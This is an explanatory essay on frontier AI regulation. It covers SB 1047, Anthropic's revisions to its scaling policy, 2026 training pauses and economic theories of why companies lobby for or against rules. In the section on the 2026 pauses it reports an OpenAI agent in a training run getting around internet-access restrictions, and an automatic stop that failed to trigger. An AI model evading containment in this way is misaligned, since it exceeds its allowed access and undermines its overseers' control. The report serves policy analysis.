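- The strictest safeguards might be impossible for one company. The research organisation RAND had concluded that security against the most capable state attackers was "currently not possible" and would probably need government help.
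- Governments had moved slowly, and the political climate had turned against regulation.

Competition was another reason. Anthropic argued in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that if one developer paused while others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. An executive told TIME, as quoted in Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

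Slow governments and careless competitors are reasons to want a law that binds everyone. Ambiguous tests are a problem for a law too, because a court applying SB 1047 would have had to use the same inconclusive evidence to decide whether a risk was "unreasonable".

Another justification, reported by Williams and Freund, is that the old policy gave Anthropic an incentive not to declare that a model had crossed a threshold, since doing so could trigger expensive safeguards or a pause. SB 1047 would have created a similar incentive because developers would have assessed their own models first, but an auditor, an employee or the Attorney General could have challenged the assessment.

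Anthropic's new policy makes most of its promises to delay depend on competitors. If Anthropic is about to develop a model that could automate the work of top research teams, and has clear evidence that no rival is close, it will delay until it can make a strong argument that it has contained the risk, or until it loses its lead. If all its rivals at that level have strong safeguards, it will delay until it matches them. It doesn't promise to delay if a close rival lacks strong safeguards, although it says it would "strongly consider" pausing in other cases. Anthropic did not lower its existing safeguards.

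Critics thought Anthropic had broken its word. The blogger thezvi reports in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that some people now regard all such commitments by AI companies as worthless. Williams and Freund were also unhappy at first, but they warmed to the change because they had never expected Anthropic to pause and preferred an honest policy to one it would not follow. They still worried that the company would be "grading its own homework".

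Anthropic has kept editing the policy, issuing five versions between February and July 2026 that strengthened some commitments and weakened others. In April, Anthropic let its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps oversee the company, request outside reviews of its risk reports. In July, it stopped promising to show the unredacted reports to all staff with regular clearance and instead promised to show them to at least 200 employees. The chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy propose changes, and the board approves them after consulting the trust, without needing a regulator's agreement.

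### The pauses of 2026

OpenAI had to stop a training run on 20 September 2026, when an agent in it got around restrictions on internet access. According to Business Standard's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs*, the run should have stopped automatically but did not, which caused confusion about whether anyone should stop it. Staff ended it manually about two and a half hours after a human reviewer acknowledged the alert.

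OpenAI then chose to pause all other training and evaluation of its most capable models, along with any use of tools by those models. It set its own conditions for resuming, which were to confirm that it had closed the gap and to test the system further. It also decided never to resume training the model involved. Other training resumed on 1 October, 11 days after the incident, according to Radar Digital's *OpenAI resumes AI training with internet blocked* (2026).

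The incident is good evidence that a leading developer can stop its own training and would do so without a law. It also shows that the shutdown duty might have improved on existing practice even at a company that hosts its models. SB 1047 required the capability to shut down "promptly" but did not define the word, so it is unclear whether a delay of two and a half hours would have met the standard. But the developer would have had to re-evaluate its shutdown capability every year, and the annual audit would also have covered it. Either check might have found that the automatic stop did not work.

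Anthropic's clearest case came later and did not follow an incident. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reported that the four biggest AI companies had endorsed a slower pace of development in September. On 30 November, Amodei announced that Anthropic had postponed the main stage of training for its next model from November until at least January. *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026) reports that he called the decision proactive. Anthropic would also wait 14 days after training each new frontier model before using it for research into more capable ones.

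The delay did not cover smaller research projects, according to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026). Anthropic moved dozens of engineers from improving its models to safety and security work, began moving more than 100 other employees, and said it would extend the delay if it was not satisfied by January.

Nine months after dropping its pledge to pause, Anthropic voluntarily delayed a major model. The company seems to have been willing to stop but did not want to be bound to do so.

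Customers also notice a delay in training less than any other kind of stop, so it is weak evidence that a company would withdraw a model already earning money, which a full shutdown could have involved.

### What would compliance have cost?

Dollar figures are scarce, and people who commented on the cost usually had a stake in the answer. The Assembly committee that called the bill "not onerous" was amending it and defending it against critics. Anthropic said in 2026 that it had implemented its current safeguards against chemical and biological weapons at "reasonable costs", but it had an interest in showing that its policy had worked. It also warned that stricter safeguards might be less affordable.

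Delay may burden developers more than tests and paperwork. In The Business Times' *‘Beyond our control’*, Anthropic's Amodei describes six weeks as "very substantial" when leading American companies are "rarely more than a few months apart". A six-week delay would use up half of a three-month lead. According to Business Standard's *Is AI development outpacing human control?*, OpenAI said that its September pause also put it at a competitive disadvantage, and asked for common standards so that cautious companies would not lose out. Both companies were asking for rules that would bind their rivals, which gave them a reason to stress the disadvantages of stopping alone.

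It is unclear whether investors shared the concern. Anthropic's shares, which had been listed less than two weeks earlier, rose by more than 10 percent on the day it announced the delay. But they had fallen the week before, and Reuters reported the same day that Anthropic was planning an announcement about encryption, so the rise is weak evidence of what investors thought of the delay.

### What a law adds to a promise

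A law, unlike a company's voluntary pledge, can be enforced by outsiders. When Anthropic withdrew its pledge, critics could complain, but no official could take legal action. Under SB 1047, the Attorney General could have sued developers that broke the rules. The bill would also have stopped developers from using contracts to pass their liability to customers, and let courts disregard corporate structures set up to avoid paying.

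SB 1047 would also have imposed requirements that a company could not drop on its own. A developer could still have rewritten its safety plan, as long as the plan explained how changes would be made and the developer published a redacted copy within 30 days of any material change. Anthropic could therefore have dropped its pledge to pause training, which the bill did not require, but not the audits, the shutdown duty or the ban on releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk. That ban had no exception for a company whose rivals were less careful.

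The same duties would have applied to competitors, so caution would have put a developer at less of a disadvantage. Amodei argued in November 2026 that only legislation could make the whole industry comply. But a California law could not have bound every competitor. The Seoul signatories included companies from China and the United Arab Emirates, and California would have struggled to enforce its rules against a foreign developer with no business in the state. The main duties also would not have applied where they strictly conflicted with a developer's contract with the federal government.

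SB 1047 would not have set a completely fixed standard of care, even for the companies it covered, because the standard depended partly on industry practice. Williams and Freund feared that other companies would use Anthropic's rewrite as an excuse to weaken their own commitments. If they had all done so, each would have looked reasonable compared with the others. The bill made comparisons with rivals relevant but not conclusive, so a judge could still have found the whole industry careless.

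## What do economic theories of regulation predict companies will lobby for?

By late 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic were both asking for rules that would bind their rivals. Two years earlier, most of the industry had fought SB 1047, a California bill that would have bound several of those rivals. Economists have theories that could explain either position, but a theory that fits any behavior cannot help predict whether companies would have accepted the bill. The theories become useful once each has conditions under which it should fail.

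Most of them began with railways, airlines and tariffs, where the main issue was price. Applying them to safety rules takes some translation.

### Olson on who bothers to lobby

The economist Mancur Olson argued in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965) that people who share an interest often fail to act on it. If a group wins a favourable law, every member benefits, including those who did nothing, so each member does better by leaving the work to others. One member's share of the benefit may be large enough to justify paying for the whole effort if the group is small, but not if it is large.

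Suppose a national safety rule would cost four frontier developers $2 billion in total and benefit 100 million residents by $30 each. The benefits would total $3 billion, leaving the country $1 billion better off. The largest developer would bear 40 percent of the cost, or $800 million. A $20 million campaign against the rule would pay for itself if it raised the chance of defeat by more than 2.5 percentage points (20 ÷ 800), and a company could easily believe that good lobbyists would achieve this.

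A resident has $30 at stake. Even a $1 donation would be worth making only if it raised the rule's chance of passing by more than 3.3 percentage points, which no $1 donation does. Together the residents could match the developer's campaign by giving 20 cents each. But each of them gets the $30 if the rule passes, whether or not they paid, and collecting 20 cents from a stranger probably costs more than 20 cents. Most residents won't learn that the rule exists, because an hour of their time is worth more than they could expect to gain by reading about it.

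Developers can also leave the lobbying to each other. The other three would benefit from the largest company's campaign for free, and a company bearing 10 percent of the rules' cost would pay for a $20 million campaign alone only if it shifted the odds by at least 10 points. Olson therefore expected the largest members of a group to pay more than their share. Some worthwhile campaigns would still not happen. If $20 million shifted the odds by only two points, it would be worth $40 million to the four companies together but $16 million to the largest, which would refuse to pay unless the others contributed. Trade associations help fund such campaigns, partly because they can sell their members other services and lobby with the proceeds.

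Later research supports looking at individual companies. The economist Bombardini found evidence that the mix of firms in an industry is related to how much trade protection the industry receives, and built a model in which each firm decides for itself whether to lobby.

For AI, Olson's theory predicts loud opposition from a few developers and silence from the public. It does not easily explain why people organise when they have little money at stake. For example, a $30 benefit does not explain why advocacy groups sponsored SB 1047. One possible explanation is that a few donors who care intensely about a cause can fund a campaign by themselves, much as the largest developer can. Olson's theory also does not predict what a company will ask for. A developer with $800 million at stake could try to defeat the rule, amend it, or extend it to a competitor that was not covered.

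### Stigler on what industries ask for

George Stigler argued in *The theory of economic regulation* (1971) that industries usually acquire regulation themselves, and then shape and run it for their own benefit. Economists had generally assumed that governments regulate to protect the public. Stigler is now closely associated with the phrase "regulatory capture", but he never used it in the article, as Carrigan and Coglianese point out in *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"*.

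In Stigler's account, politicians need votes and money, which industries can supply. In return, an industry may want four things from the state: subsidies, control over the entry of new competitors, measures that suppress substitutes or support complementary products, and price-fixing. He thought that any industry with enough political power would "seek to control entry".

Stigler argued that industries prefer entry controls to cash because newcomers dilute a subsidy. The American oil industry had obtained import quotas, which cost consumers at least $5 billion a year in higher prices. The industry would have gained as much from about half that sum in cash, but existing refiners would have had to share the cash with every new refiner it attracted. Import quotas avoided that problem. Stigler also noted that the Civil Aeronautics Board had not allowed any new trunk airlines since its creation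 in 1938.

In AI, subsidies could mean public money for computing power, and the entry control would be a licence to train large models. Open-weight models are the obvious substitute for a paid service, so a developer that sells access might want rules that make publishing weights harder. Data centres and electricity are complements, so developers might seek subsidies for them, as the airlines in Stigler's example did for airports. Price-fixing has no close equivalent in the debate over frontier safety.

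Stigler did not think industries got everything they wanted. Regulation brings procedural delays and gives outsiders a say in decisions the industry would rather make alone. Small firms also tend to do better under regulation than their market share would suggest, because they have votes and sympathetic legislators. When the government first allocated oil import quotas, the smallest refiners received quotas equal to 11.4 percent of their daily oil input, while the largest received 3.8 percent. An AI law that exempts small developers would fit this pattern, and the exemption would limit how far large developers could use the law to keep newcomers out.

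Stigler tested the theory on state weight limits for lorries in the early 1930s, when railways were losing freight to road transport. States allowed heavier lorries when their farmers owned more lorries, when railway journeys were longer (so lorries competed less with railways), and when their roads were better. These three factors explained about half of the variation between states in the limits for four-wheel lorries. His second test, on when states began licensing occupations such as barbers and dentists, was less successful. Over half of the estimated effects were statistically insignificant, and Stigler conceded that the results were not robust.

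The theory's main difficulty is that industries often oppose regulation when it is first proposed. Stigler treated burdensome rules as exceptions. Sam Peltzman, another Chicago economist, disagreed in an essay in *George Stigler 50 Years Later* (Lancieri, Zingales and colleagues, 2022), pointing out that industries had resisted the consumer laws of the early twentieth century, the labour laws of the New Deal, and the social regulation of the 1970s. Once those laws existed, the same industries usually gained a prominent role in how agencies applied them. Companies tend to prefer the rules they already have, because they have learned to work within existing institutions and any large change makes some of that knowledge worthless.

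Peltzman saw this himself in 1971, when he sat on a government committee that wanted more competition between lorries and railways. The House Republican leader, Gerald Ford, told the committee that most members of Congress had truckers and a branch of the drivers' union in their districts, and the plan failed. Ford revived it as president in 1975. By then inflation had made falling prices politically valuable, and the bankrupt Penn Central railway was costing Congress billions. Peltzman concluded that large changes come, whether or not the industry wants them, when the existing arrangement becomes too much of a burden for politicians to keep. He admitted economists still had no good theory of when regulation begins or ends.

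Stigler's theory is least reliable when a law creates new duties in an industry that has few, as SB 1047 would have done. Peltzman's version of the theory predicts that developers would first resist such a law, then help to shape whatever passed.

### Peltzman on why nobody wins completely

Peltzman had already tried to repair Stigler's theory in *Toward a More General Theory of Regulation* (1976). In his model, an official who sets a price wants as much political support as possible. Support, M, depends on the price, p, and on the industry's profit, π:

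M = M(p, π)

Support falls as the price rises, because consumers are also voters, and it rises with profit, because the industry rewards its friends. The official cannot choose the two separately, because profit depends on price:

π = f(p)

Raising the price slightly therefore has two effects on support. It loses some directly, at the rate ∂M/∂p, which is negative. It also raises profit by f′(p), and each extra dollar of profit gains support at the rate ∂M/∂π. The official should stop when the gain and the loss cancel out:

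∂M/∂p + (∂M/∂π) × f′(p) = 0

This rearranges to:

f′(p) = −(∂M/∂p) ÷ (∂M/∂π)

The right-hand side is positive, so profit must still be rising at the price the official chooses. A monopolist would raise the price until profit stopped rising, at f′(p) = 0, so the official's price is below the monopoly price. As long as profit brings some support, it is also above the price at which the industry earns only a normal return. Capture is partial because each further favour to the industry loses the official more votes and brings the industry less profit than the last.

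Peltzman wrote about prices, but the same reasoning can be adapted to safety rules by replacing the price with strictness, s. The official then maximises M(s, π), and profit depends on strictness. Suppose voters want stricter rules than the industry does, and that stricter rules reduce profit. The condition becomes:

∂M/∂s + (∂M/∂π) × f′(s) = 0

The effects on votes are now reversed. A stricter rule wins votes directly but loses them by lowering profits, so the official chooses a rule stricter than the industry wants but weaker than voters want.

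In an invented example, strictness runs from 0 to 10 and voters prefer 8. Suppose that voters' dissatisfaction and companies' lost profits are each proportional to the square of the gap between the actual rule and the one they prefer, and that the official weights voters' dissatisfaction at some multiple of companies' profits. The official's best choice is then the weighted average of the two preferred levels.

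| Situation | Companies prefer | Weight on voters, with companies at 1 | Official chooses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voters pay moderate attention | 2 | 3 | 6.5 |
| Voters pay little attention | 2 | 1 | 5.0 |
| An accident makes voters care more | 2 | 9 | 7.4 |
| Companies want rules that keep rivals out | 10 | 3 | 8.5 |

In the last row, companies want stricter rules than voters do, and they get the official to choose a stricter rule than voters prefer. Influence in the model moves the rule towards what companies want, which need not be a weaker rule.

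The adaptation suggests that a developer would lobby hard even against a law it expected to pass, because any reduction in strictness would benefit it. It also suggests that legislators would often amend a safety bill without abandoning it. In his original model, Peltzman expected officials to favour producers in a slump and consumers in a boom. If the same applies to safety, officials would treat a struggling AI industry more leniently than a prosperous one.

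Nobody can observe M directly, so someone can explain almost any law afterwards by choosing suitable weights for voters and profits. The model's predictions about changes can still be tested. If an accident made voters much more worried about AI and nothing else changed, rules should become stricter. This prediction assumes that voters can tell a strict rule from a weak one, which is harder with a safety protocol than with an electricity bill.

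### Grossman and Helpman on what contributions can buy

Grossman and Helpman's *Protection for Sale* (1994) modelled the bargain between lobbies and officials more explicitly. In their model, each lobby tells the government how much it will contribute for each possible policy, offering more for the policies it prefers. The government, which values both contributions and voters' welfare, then chooses a policy.

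Goldberg and Maggi (1999), in *Protection for Sale*, their empirical test of the theory, write the government's aim as:

G = βW + (1 − β)C

Here W is the welfare of the whole population, including the owners of companies, and C is total contributions. The weight β ranges from 0, where the government cares only about contributions, to 1, where it ignores them.

Grossman and Helpman applied the model to tariffs. In Goldberg and Maggi's version, the tariff t on an industry's imports satisfies:

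t ÷ (1 + t) = [(I − α) ÷ (β ÷ (1 − β) + α)] × (z ÷ e)

I is 1 if the industry has a lobby and 0 if it doesn't, and α is the share of the population that some lobby represents. z is the ratio of domestic output to imports, and e measures how sharply imports fall when their price rises. An organised industry gets more protection when it has more output to protect, and less when a tariff would do more damage to the economy.

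The formula predicts free trade if the government cares only about welfare, or if every industry has a lobby and every citizen belongs to one, since the lobbies' demands then cancel out. Applied loosely to AI, the formula implies that organised safety groups and customers could reduce developers' influence even if officials still valued contributions as much. It also suggests that developers should find it easiest to weaken duties that cost them a great deal and protect the public only a little.

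Goldberg and Maggi tested the model on American trade barriers from 1983. The pattern broadly matched the theory's predictions, but they estimated β at about 0.98, which means the government acted as if a dollar of public welfare mattered about 49 times as much as a dollar of contributions.

In the earlier example, defeating the safety rule would leave the public $1 billion worse off, even after counting the developers' savings. At that estimate, the developers would have to contribute $49 billion to offset that loss, but they would save only $2 billion. The largest developer's $20 million would be enough by itself only if the official valued contributions 50 times as much as public welfare.

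Companies do lobby, so either the estimate does not apply to AI or their spending influences officials in some other way. Lobbyists may change what officials believe about W. If the developers could persuade the official that the rule would cost $4 billion, the official would think it did more harm than good and reject it even without a contribution. Much of the campaign against SB 1047 took this form, with predictions about startups, open models and companies leaving California.

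The test may also be weak. *Protection for Sale or Surge Protection?* (Imai, Katayama and Krishna, 2006) simulated a simpler world in which the government protects organised industries whenever imports surge. The standard method produced estimates consistent with Grossman and Helpman's theory there too. A good fit is therefore only modest evidence that governments and lobbies bargain as the theory describes.

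### What would prove capture?

A company can lobby for a policy and get it without having captured anyone, because the policy may have been a good one. In *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (2014), Daniel Carpenter and David Moss argued that people accuse regulators of capture too easily. They defined capture as industry, by its own intent and action, repeatedly directing regulation away from the public interest and towards industry's interests.

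Their standard of proof has three parts. Someone alleging capture must first say what the public interest requires, in a form that evidence could disprove. They must then show that the industry meant to change the policy and acted to do so. Finally, they must show that policy moved away from the public interest as a result.

Newsom's veto of SB 1047 shows how hard it is to prove regulatory capture, even when companies get the outcome they wanted. The companies' intent and action are easy to document because they wrote letters asking for a veto. But people still dispute whether the bill would have served the public, and it is unclear whether the letters changed Newsom's mind. His veto message focused on how the bill chose which models to cover, while the trade groups had focused on liability.

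In AI, the public interest is hard even to define. Wei, Ezell and colleagues interviewed 17 AI policy experts for their 2024 study, *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* None of the experts then worked for companies that develop general-purpose models. They named 14 goals for regulation. Preventing harm came up in 15 interviews, but no other goal came up in more than seven. An expert who cares most about innovation and one who cares most about safety could disagree about whether the same weak law was a result of regulatory capture. Most of the experts did not think AI companies had yet captured American policy, though many worried about the companies' influence.

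Carpenter and Moss also distinguished strong capture, where the public would be better off without the regulation, from weak capture, where industry has made the regulation less useful but the public is still better off with it. Industry influence is a reason to have no regulation only if the capture is strong, though critics of regulation sometimes treat any sign of influence as reason enough.

### Stricter rules or weaker ones?

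Stigler mainly had entry-barrier capture in mind, in which a developer would lobby for stricter rules to keep competitors out. Carpenter added corrosive capture, in which a developer would lobby for weaker rules. A theory that allows both must explain when to expect each, or no lobbying letter could count as evidence against it.

A company should support a rule when the profits the rule protects from competitors exceed the cost of complying. The largest developer in the example would pay $800 million to comply. If the rule also kept out a newcomer that would otherwise take $1 billion of its profits, the developer would gain $200 million overall and should support the rule. If the newcomer would have taken only $500 million, the developer would lose $300 million and should oppose it.

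Entry-barrier capture is therefore more likely when compliance has a large fixed cost that newcomers must pay and customers have no exempt or foreign alternative. Corrosive capture is more likely when the burden grows with a company's size or falls mainly on companies already in the market. A law may contain both kinds of duty. An annual audit may cost a small developer nearly as much as a large one, whereas liability for catastrophes is a greater risk for companies with more customers and more money to lose.

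SB 1047 would have done little to keep most startups out of the market, because it exempted models that cost less than $100 million to train. It could have burdened a new company trying to reach the frontier. It was also harder on developers that published their weights, which might have helped companies that hosted their own models. But the final bill's liability rules and audits would have applied to every established developer whose models crossed the thresholds. On this reasoning, most of them should have wanted a weaker bill.

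Some writers nevertheless expect AI companies to seek strict rules. Dickinson (2026), in *Law Proofing the Future*, draws on Olson and Stigler to argue that new technology laws tend to entrench established firms, because companies such as Google and Facebook are likely to shape the rules meant to constrain them. He prefers to leave AI to general law, such as negligence and contract law. The R Street Institute, a think tank that favours free markets, expects established developers to support onerous rules to raise their rivals' costs. It points out that leadership in AI has passed between five or six companies, with another ten close behind, and that prices adjusted for quality have fallen by about 80 percent since 2023. Companies facing this much competition have a motive to seek protection from it.

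But a motive is not enough, since the rule also has to hurt rivals more than it hurts the company asking for it. The institute's second motive is that companies get involved early to head off something worse, which would often lead them to ask for a weak law. Suppose a mild rule would cost the largest developer $100 million but make the $800 million rule less likely. Supporting the mild rule saves the developer money on average if it reduces the chance of the expensive one by more than 12.5 percentage points. The developer would then publicly support regulation while trying to get less of it. A company's endorsement therefore means little without knowing which law the company expected to face otherwise.

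The experts Wei and colleagues interviewed mostly feared corrosive capture, in which industry obtains weak rules or none. Some cited attempts to soften the European Union's AI Act by widening its exemption for open-source models and raising its computing thresholds. The interviews took place in January and February 2024, before most of the fight over SB 1047. They are evidence of what informed outsiders expected, but they cannot show what companies wanted in private.

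### Culpepper on quiet issues

The political scientist Pepper Culpepper argued in *Quiet Politics and Business Power* (2011) that business influence depends heavily on salience, meaning how much attention voters pay to an issue. He studied the rules on corporate takeovers in France, Germany, the Netherlands and Japan. Managers usually got the rules they wanted when few voters were paying attention, but their advantage shrank when an issue became prominent.

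When voters are not interested in an issue, politicians have little reason to become experts on it, so they defer to company managers, who know the subject. Managers can also afford lobbyists and often sit on the informal committees that draft the rules. These advantages matter less once the issue gets prominent news coverage, because politicians can then win votes by opposing the companies, and journalists start seeking other views.

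This fits with later work by Grossman and Helpman, in which political parties behave as if they were weighing the interests of lobbies against those of informed voters, and giving no weight to voters who know nothing about the issue. In the adapted version of Peltzman's model, voters get more weight when an issue is more salient, as in the table's row for after an accident.

For AI, Culpepper's argument suggests that companies will get their way more often on technical definitions, reporting deadlines and auditing standards than on whether to have a safety law at all. It also suggests that they will prefer to keep these disputes out of public view. Andreessen Horowitz instead campaigned publicly against SB 1047. Public attention helps whichever side voters favour, which is not always the side that wants stricter rules, so the firm may have hoped to rally voters who shared its view. It may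 also have thought it was losing the argument in private.

The salience of an AI bill is also hard to measure. Culpepper used newspaper coverage, but the technology press can cover a bill heavily while most voters have never heard of it. Companies and campaigners can also change how much attention an issue gets. If a bill becomes well known because companies are losing the argument over it, their weakness has caused the salience rather than resulted from it.

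### Predictions that evidence could contradict

1. **Olson:** the developers with the most at stake will pay for most of the lobbying, and smaller ones will leave it to them. Smaller developers spending more for each dollar they stand to lose would count against this.
2. **Stigler:** developers with political influence will ask for licences or other limits on new competitors. It would count against him if they had that influence and consistently opposed licensing.
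3. **Peltzman:** developers will resist a new safety law, and legislators will pass something between what developers and voters want. A serious accident that alarms voters should make the next law stricter. The prediction fails if developers get everything they asked for even after such an accident.
4. **Grossman and Helpman:** developers will win concessions most easily on duties that cost them a lot and protect the public only a little. If legislators drop cheap, valuable safeguards and keep expensive, useless ones, the theory is in trouble.
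5. **Entry-barrier capture:** a developer will support a strict rule when its rivals would lose more from the rule than it would pay itself. A developer that supports a rule falling mainly on itself, with no harsher law in prospect, must have some other motive.
6. **Corrosive capture:** developers will seek narrower duties, later deadlines and weaker enforcement when the cost falls mainly on them. Requests for stronger enforcement against themselves would contradict this.
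7. **Culpepper:** developers will get more of what they want on obscure technical provisions than on widely reported ones. He would be wrong if they did equally well on both.

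## Why would a company ask to be regulated?

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for rules that would slow down his own company. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) argued that AI was improving too fast for anyone to manage the risks, and that commercial incentives could make those risks worse. Amodei noted that people had accused Anthropic of regulatory capture because of its earlier support for regulation. According to Townhall's *Against AI Regulatory Capture* (2026), David Sacks, formerly President Trump's AI czar, promptly repeated the accusation and told the companies to stop pretending that the government had to suspend antitrust law so that they could "form a cartel".

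Sacks could be right about the effect of such rules and wrong about the motive. A company may ask for a rule because the rule would hurt competitors, because it would prevent a harsher one, or because the company would lose too much to competitors if it were careful alone. Each motive should lead the company to want a different kind of rule.

### Raising rivals' costs

Salop and Scheffman (1983), in *Raising Rivals' Costs*, argued that a company can profit by making its competitors' business more expensive. This can pay immediately, even if the rival survives, because a rival with higher costs sells less, whereas undercutting a rival on price loses money until the rival stops competing. Regulation is one way to raise rivals' costs. For example, a mandatory product standard may shut rivals out while costing the dominant company almost nothing.

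In their model, one large company sets the price and many small ones follow. A rule is sure to benefit the large company if it raises the market price by more than it raises that company's own average cost. This happens when:

ΔAC ÷ ΔMC < 1 ÷ [1 + ε ÷ ((1 − σ) × εₛ)]

ΔAC is the increase in the large company's average cost, and ΔMC is the increase in the small companies' cost of supplying one more unit. σ is the large company's market share. When the price rises, ε measures how sharply customers cut their purchases, and εₛ measures how sharply the small companies expand output.

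Suppose the large company has 60 percent of the market, ε is 1 and εₛ is 2. The right-hand side is then about 0.44, so the company profits from the rule if its own costs rise by less than about 44 cents for every dollar the rule adds to its rivals' costs. If customers could easily switch to something the rule doesn't cover, such as a foreign model, ε might be 4 and the limit would fall to about 17 cents, making the strategy much less attractive.

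In *Raising rivals fixed costs*, Hviid and Olczak point out that the traditional theory concentrated on costs that grow with output. Writing a safety plan or hiring an auditor is closer to a fixed cost, which matters mainly because it can push small companies out of the market or keep them from entering.

If a safety law cost every developer $30 million a year, a company with annual revenue of $60 billion would spend 0.05 percent of it on compliance, while one with revenue of $100 million would spend 30 percent. If the smaller company had been making a 20 percent profit on its revenue, the law would turn that $20 million profit into a $10 million loss.

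This doesn't make the law a good investment for the large company. If the small company closed and the large one picked up half its sales at the same margin, the large one would gain $10 million in profit but still pay $30 million. To break even, it would need $150 million in additional sales, so the law would have to remove several small competitors, or one that was about to become large.

Now suppose the law exempts developers with less than $500 million in revenue. The small company pays nothing, while the large one still pays its $30 million. The law no longer stops new companies from starting, but some barrier remains, because a company that grows past $500 million faces a bill worth 6 percent of its revenue.

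Legislators may choose a revenue threshold for reasons unrelated to competition. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, argued that the law should cover large developers rather than particular models, partly because rules based on a model's computing power quickly go out of date. However, a revenue threshold could miss a well-funded newcomer that trains a dangerous model before selling anything.

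There is some evidence that AI companies favour rules that suit large firms. Vipra and Korinek (2023) noted in *Market concentration implications of foundation models* that Google's chief executive had cited the European Union's data protection law as a template for regulating AI. Some analysts suspected that he liked it because large companies had coped with it better than small ones. But Google and Microsoft had also pressed the EU to put duties on companies that build products from AI models, instead of on those that supply the models. That would have shifted the burden onto their own customers as well as their competitors.

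Townhall points out that Amodei's essay asked for audits, which are a fixed cost, but did not mention product liability, which would cost Anthropic more as its sales grew. The omission is reasonable to check, but Anthropic's record doesn't fit well with the suggestion that it was avoiding liability. In 2024 it had offered to accept liability for some catastrophes in return for less enforcement before any harm occurred. Even as part of a bargain, a company trying to avoid liability would not have offered that.

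### Bootleggers and Baptists

A company that wants regulation to burden its rivals can't easily say so. Bruce Yandle's *Bootleggers and Baptists* (1983) explains how such a company might still get the rules it wants. In 1976, Yandle joined a federal council that reviewed proposed regulations, expecting to teach regulators some economics. He found that industry representatives did not always oppose costly rules, and some were afraid he would get rid of them.

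Yandle compared this to laws that close bars on Sundays. Baptists support them on moral grounds, and bootleggers support them because they can sell more illegal drink when the bars are shut. Politicians can please both and present the law as a moral one.

Sixteen years later, Yandle's *Bootleggers and Baptists in Retrospect* added that bootleggers care more about the details of a law than its principle. They want the law to ban selling alcohol on Sundays, but not drinking it. His best example was a 1977 American clean air law that required new coal-fired power stations to install expensive scrubbers, even if they burned clean coal. Environmental groups welcomed the law. Producers of dirty eastern coal did too, because their western competitors lost the advantage of selling cleaner coal.

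The AI equivalent of a scrubber requirement would be a rule that demanded a particular method when another would do. For example, a law might require developers to be able to withdraw a model after release, which no open-weight developer could do, even if its model was harmless. A law requiring every sufficiently capable model to pass the same safety test would still be harder on open-weight developers, but a harmless model could pass. Yandle also thought stricter rules for newcomers and exemptions for existing producers were signs of bootleggers' influence.

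The R Street Institute casts AI safety advocates as the Baptists and established developers as the bootleggers. It accepts that many advocates are sincere and that companies may share their concerns. But it argues that the result is the same as if companies had lobbied alone, because public fear makes it politically easier for these companies to support rules that burden smaller competitors.

If the Baptists are right about the danger, a law that helps Anthropic could also prevent a catastrophe, so the benefit to Anthropic isn't enough reason to reject it. Yandle's theory explains why some laws pass, but it doesn't show whether a particular law is worth having.

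SB 1047 is an awkward case for R Street's argument, because the bill had many "Baptists" (supporters with moral reasons) but very few "bootleggers" (supporters who stood to profit). Its failure fits Yandle's view that neither moral arguments nor money alone can get a law passed. It also suggests that most developers saw little commercial advantage in the bill.

According to Townhall, the Anthropic investors Jaan Tallinn and Dustin Moskovitz also fund AI safety groups. Their investments give them a financial stake in rules that favour Anthropic. But someone who feared AI might well fund both safety advocacy and the company that seemed most careful, so the investments are weak evidence of why they fund the advocacy.

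National security can also serve as the moral argument. *Bootleggers & Baptists* (2018), a working paper by another regulatory economist, found that which moral arguments succeed varies greatly from one administration to the next. If an administration dislikes safety rules, an AI company may do better with a national security argument about China.

### Heading off a stricter law

A company can also ask for a mild rule to avoid a harsh one, even if the rule would not affect its competitors. For the same reason, it can ask for one law to replace many. Suppose ten states each require a separate annual audit costing $10 million. A single federal audit costing $30 million would save a developer $70 million a year if it replaced the state audits. If the state laws stayed in force, it would add $30 million to the $100 million the developer already paid. A developer with this motive should therefore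 insist on preemption, the displacement of state law by federal law.

Wanting a federal law doesn't by itself show this motive. Yandle observed that environmental groups also preferred federal statutes, because lobbying Congress was easier than lobbying 50 state capitols. But they had no reason to want a federal law that cancelled stricter state ones.

A company may ask for formal rules when the alternative is officials making decisions case by case. The Next Web's *Silicon Valley backed Trump to kill AI regulation* (2026), citing Politico, reports that executives who had supported Trump's promise to leave AI alone were asking for formal rules by June 2026. By then the government had imposed export controls on Anthropic's models and managed the launch of one of OpenAI's. The executives thought this was worse than anything the Biden administration had proposed. Their request was probably sincere,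 but it shows only that they preferred predictable regulation to unpredictable regulation, not that they preferred regulation to none.

A wish to head off a stricter law is a less convincing explanation for what Amodei asked for that month. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, he said the government should be able to block the release of models that posed unacceptable risks, and he presented this as going beyond the transparency laws Anthropic had previously supported. A company trying to avoid a stricter law would usually propose something closer to the existing ones.

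### A race that nobody can leave alone

The remaining explanation is that developers want to be more careful but would lose business if they did it alone. Suppose two companies, A and B, would each make $10 billion if they moved at the same pace. If one races while the other holds back, it takes $4 billion from the cautious one. Racing also makes an accident more likely, and an accident would hurt both companies. Each company that races therefore adds $3 billion to both companies' expected losses. The payoffs, in billions of dollars, are:

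| | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | A 10, B 10 | A 3, B 11 |
| **A races** | A 11, B 3 | A 4, B 4 |

A earns $1 billion more by racing than by holding back, whatever B does, and the same is true of B. So both race and make $4 billion each, although they would have made $10 billion each if both had held back. A promise to hold back doesn't help, because each would profit by breaking it. A rule that binds both is worth $6 billion to each, so they might sincerely ask for it while continuing to race.

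Suppose there is also C, a foreign open-weight developer that the rule doesn't cover. C always races, which adds another $3 billion to everyone's expected losses. It also takes business from any company that holds back, but not from one that races.

| Business C takes from each company that holds back | A and B both race | A rule binds A and B | What each gains from the rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| C doesn't exist | 4 | 10 | 6 |
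| $2 billion | 1 | 5 | 4 |
| $4 billion | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| $8 billion | 1 | −1 | −2 |

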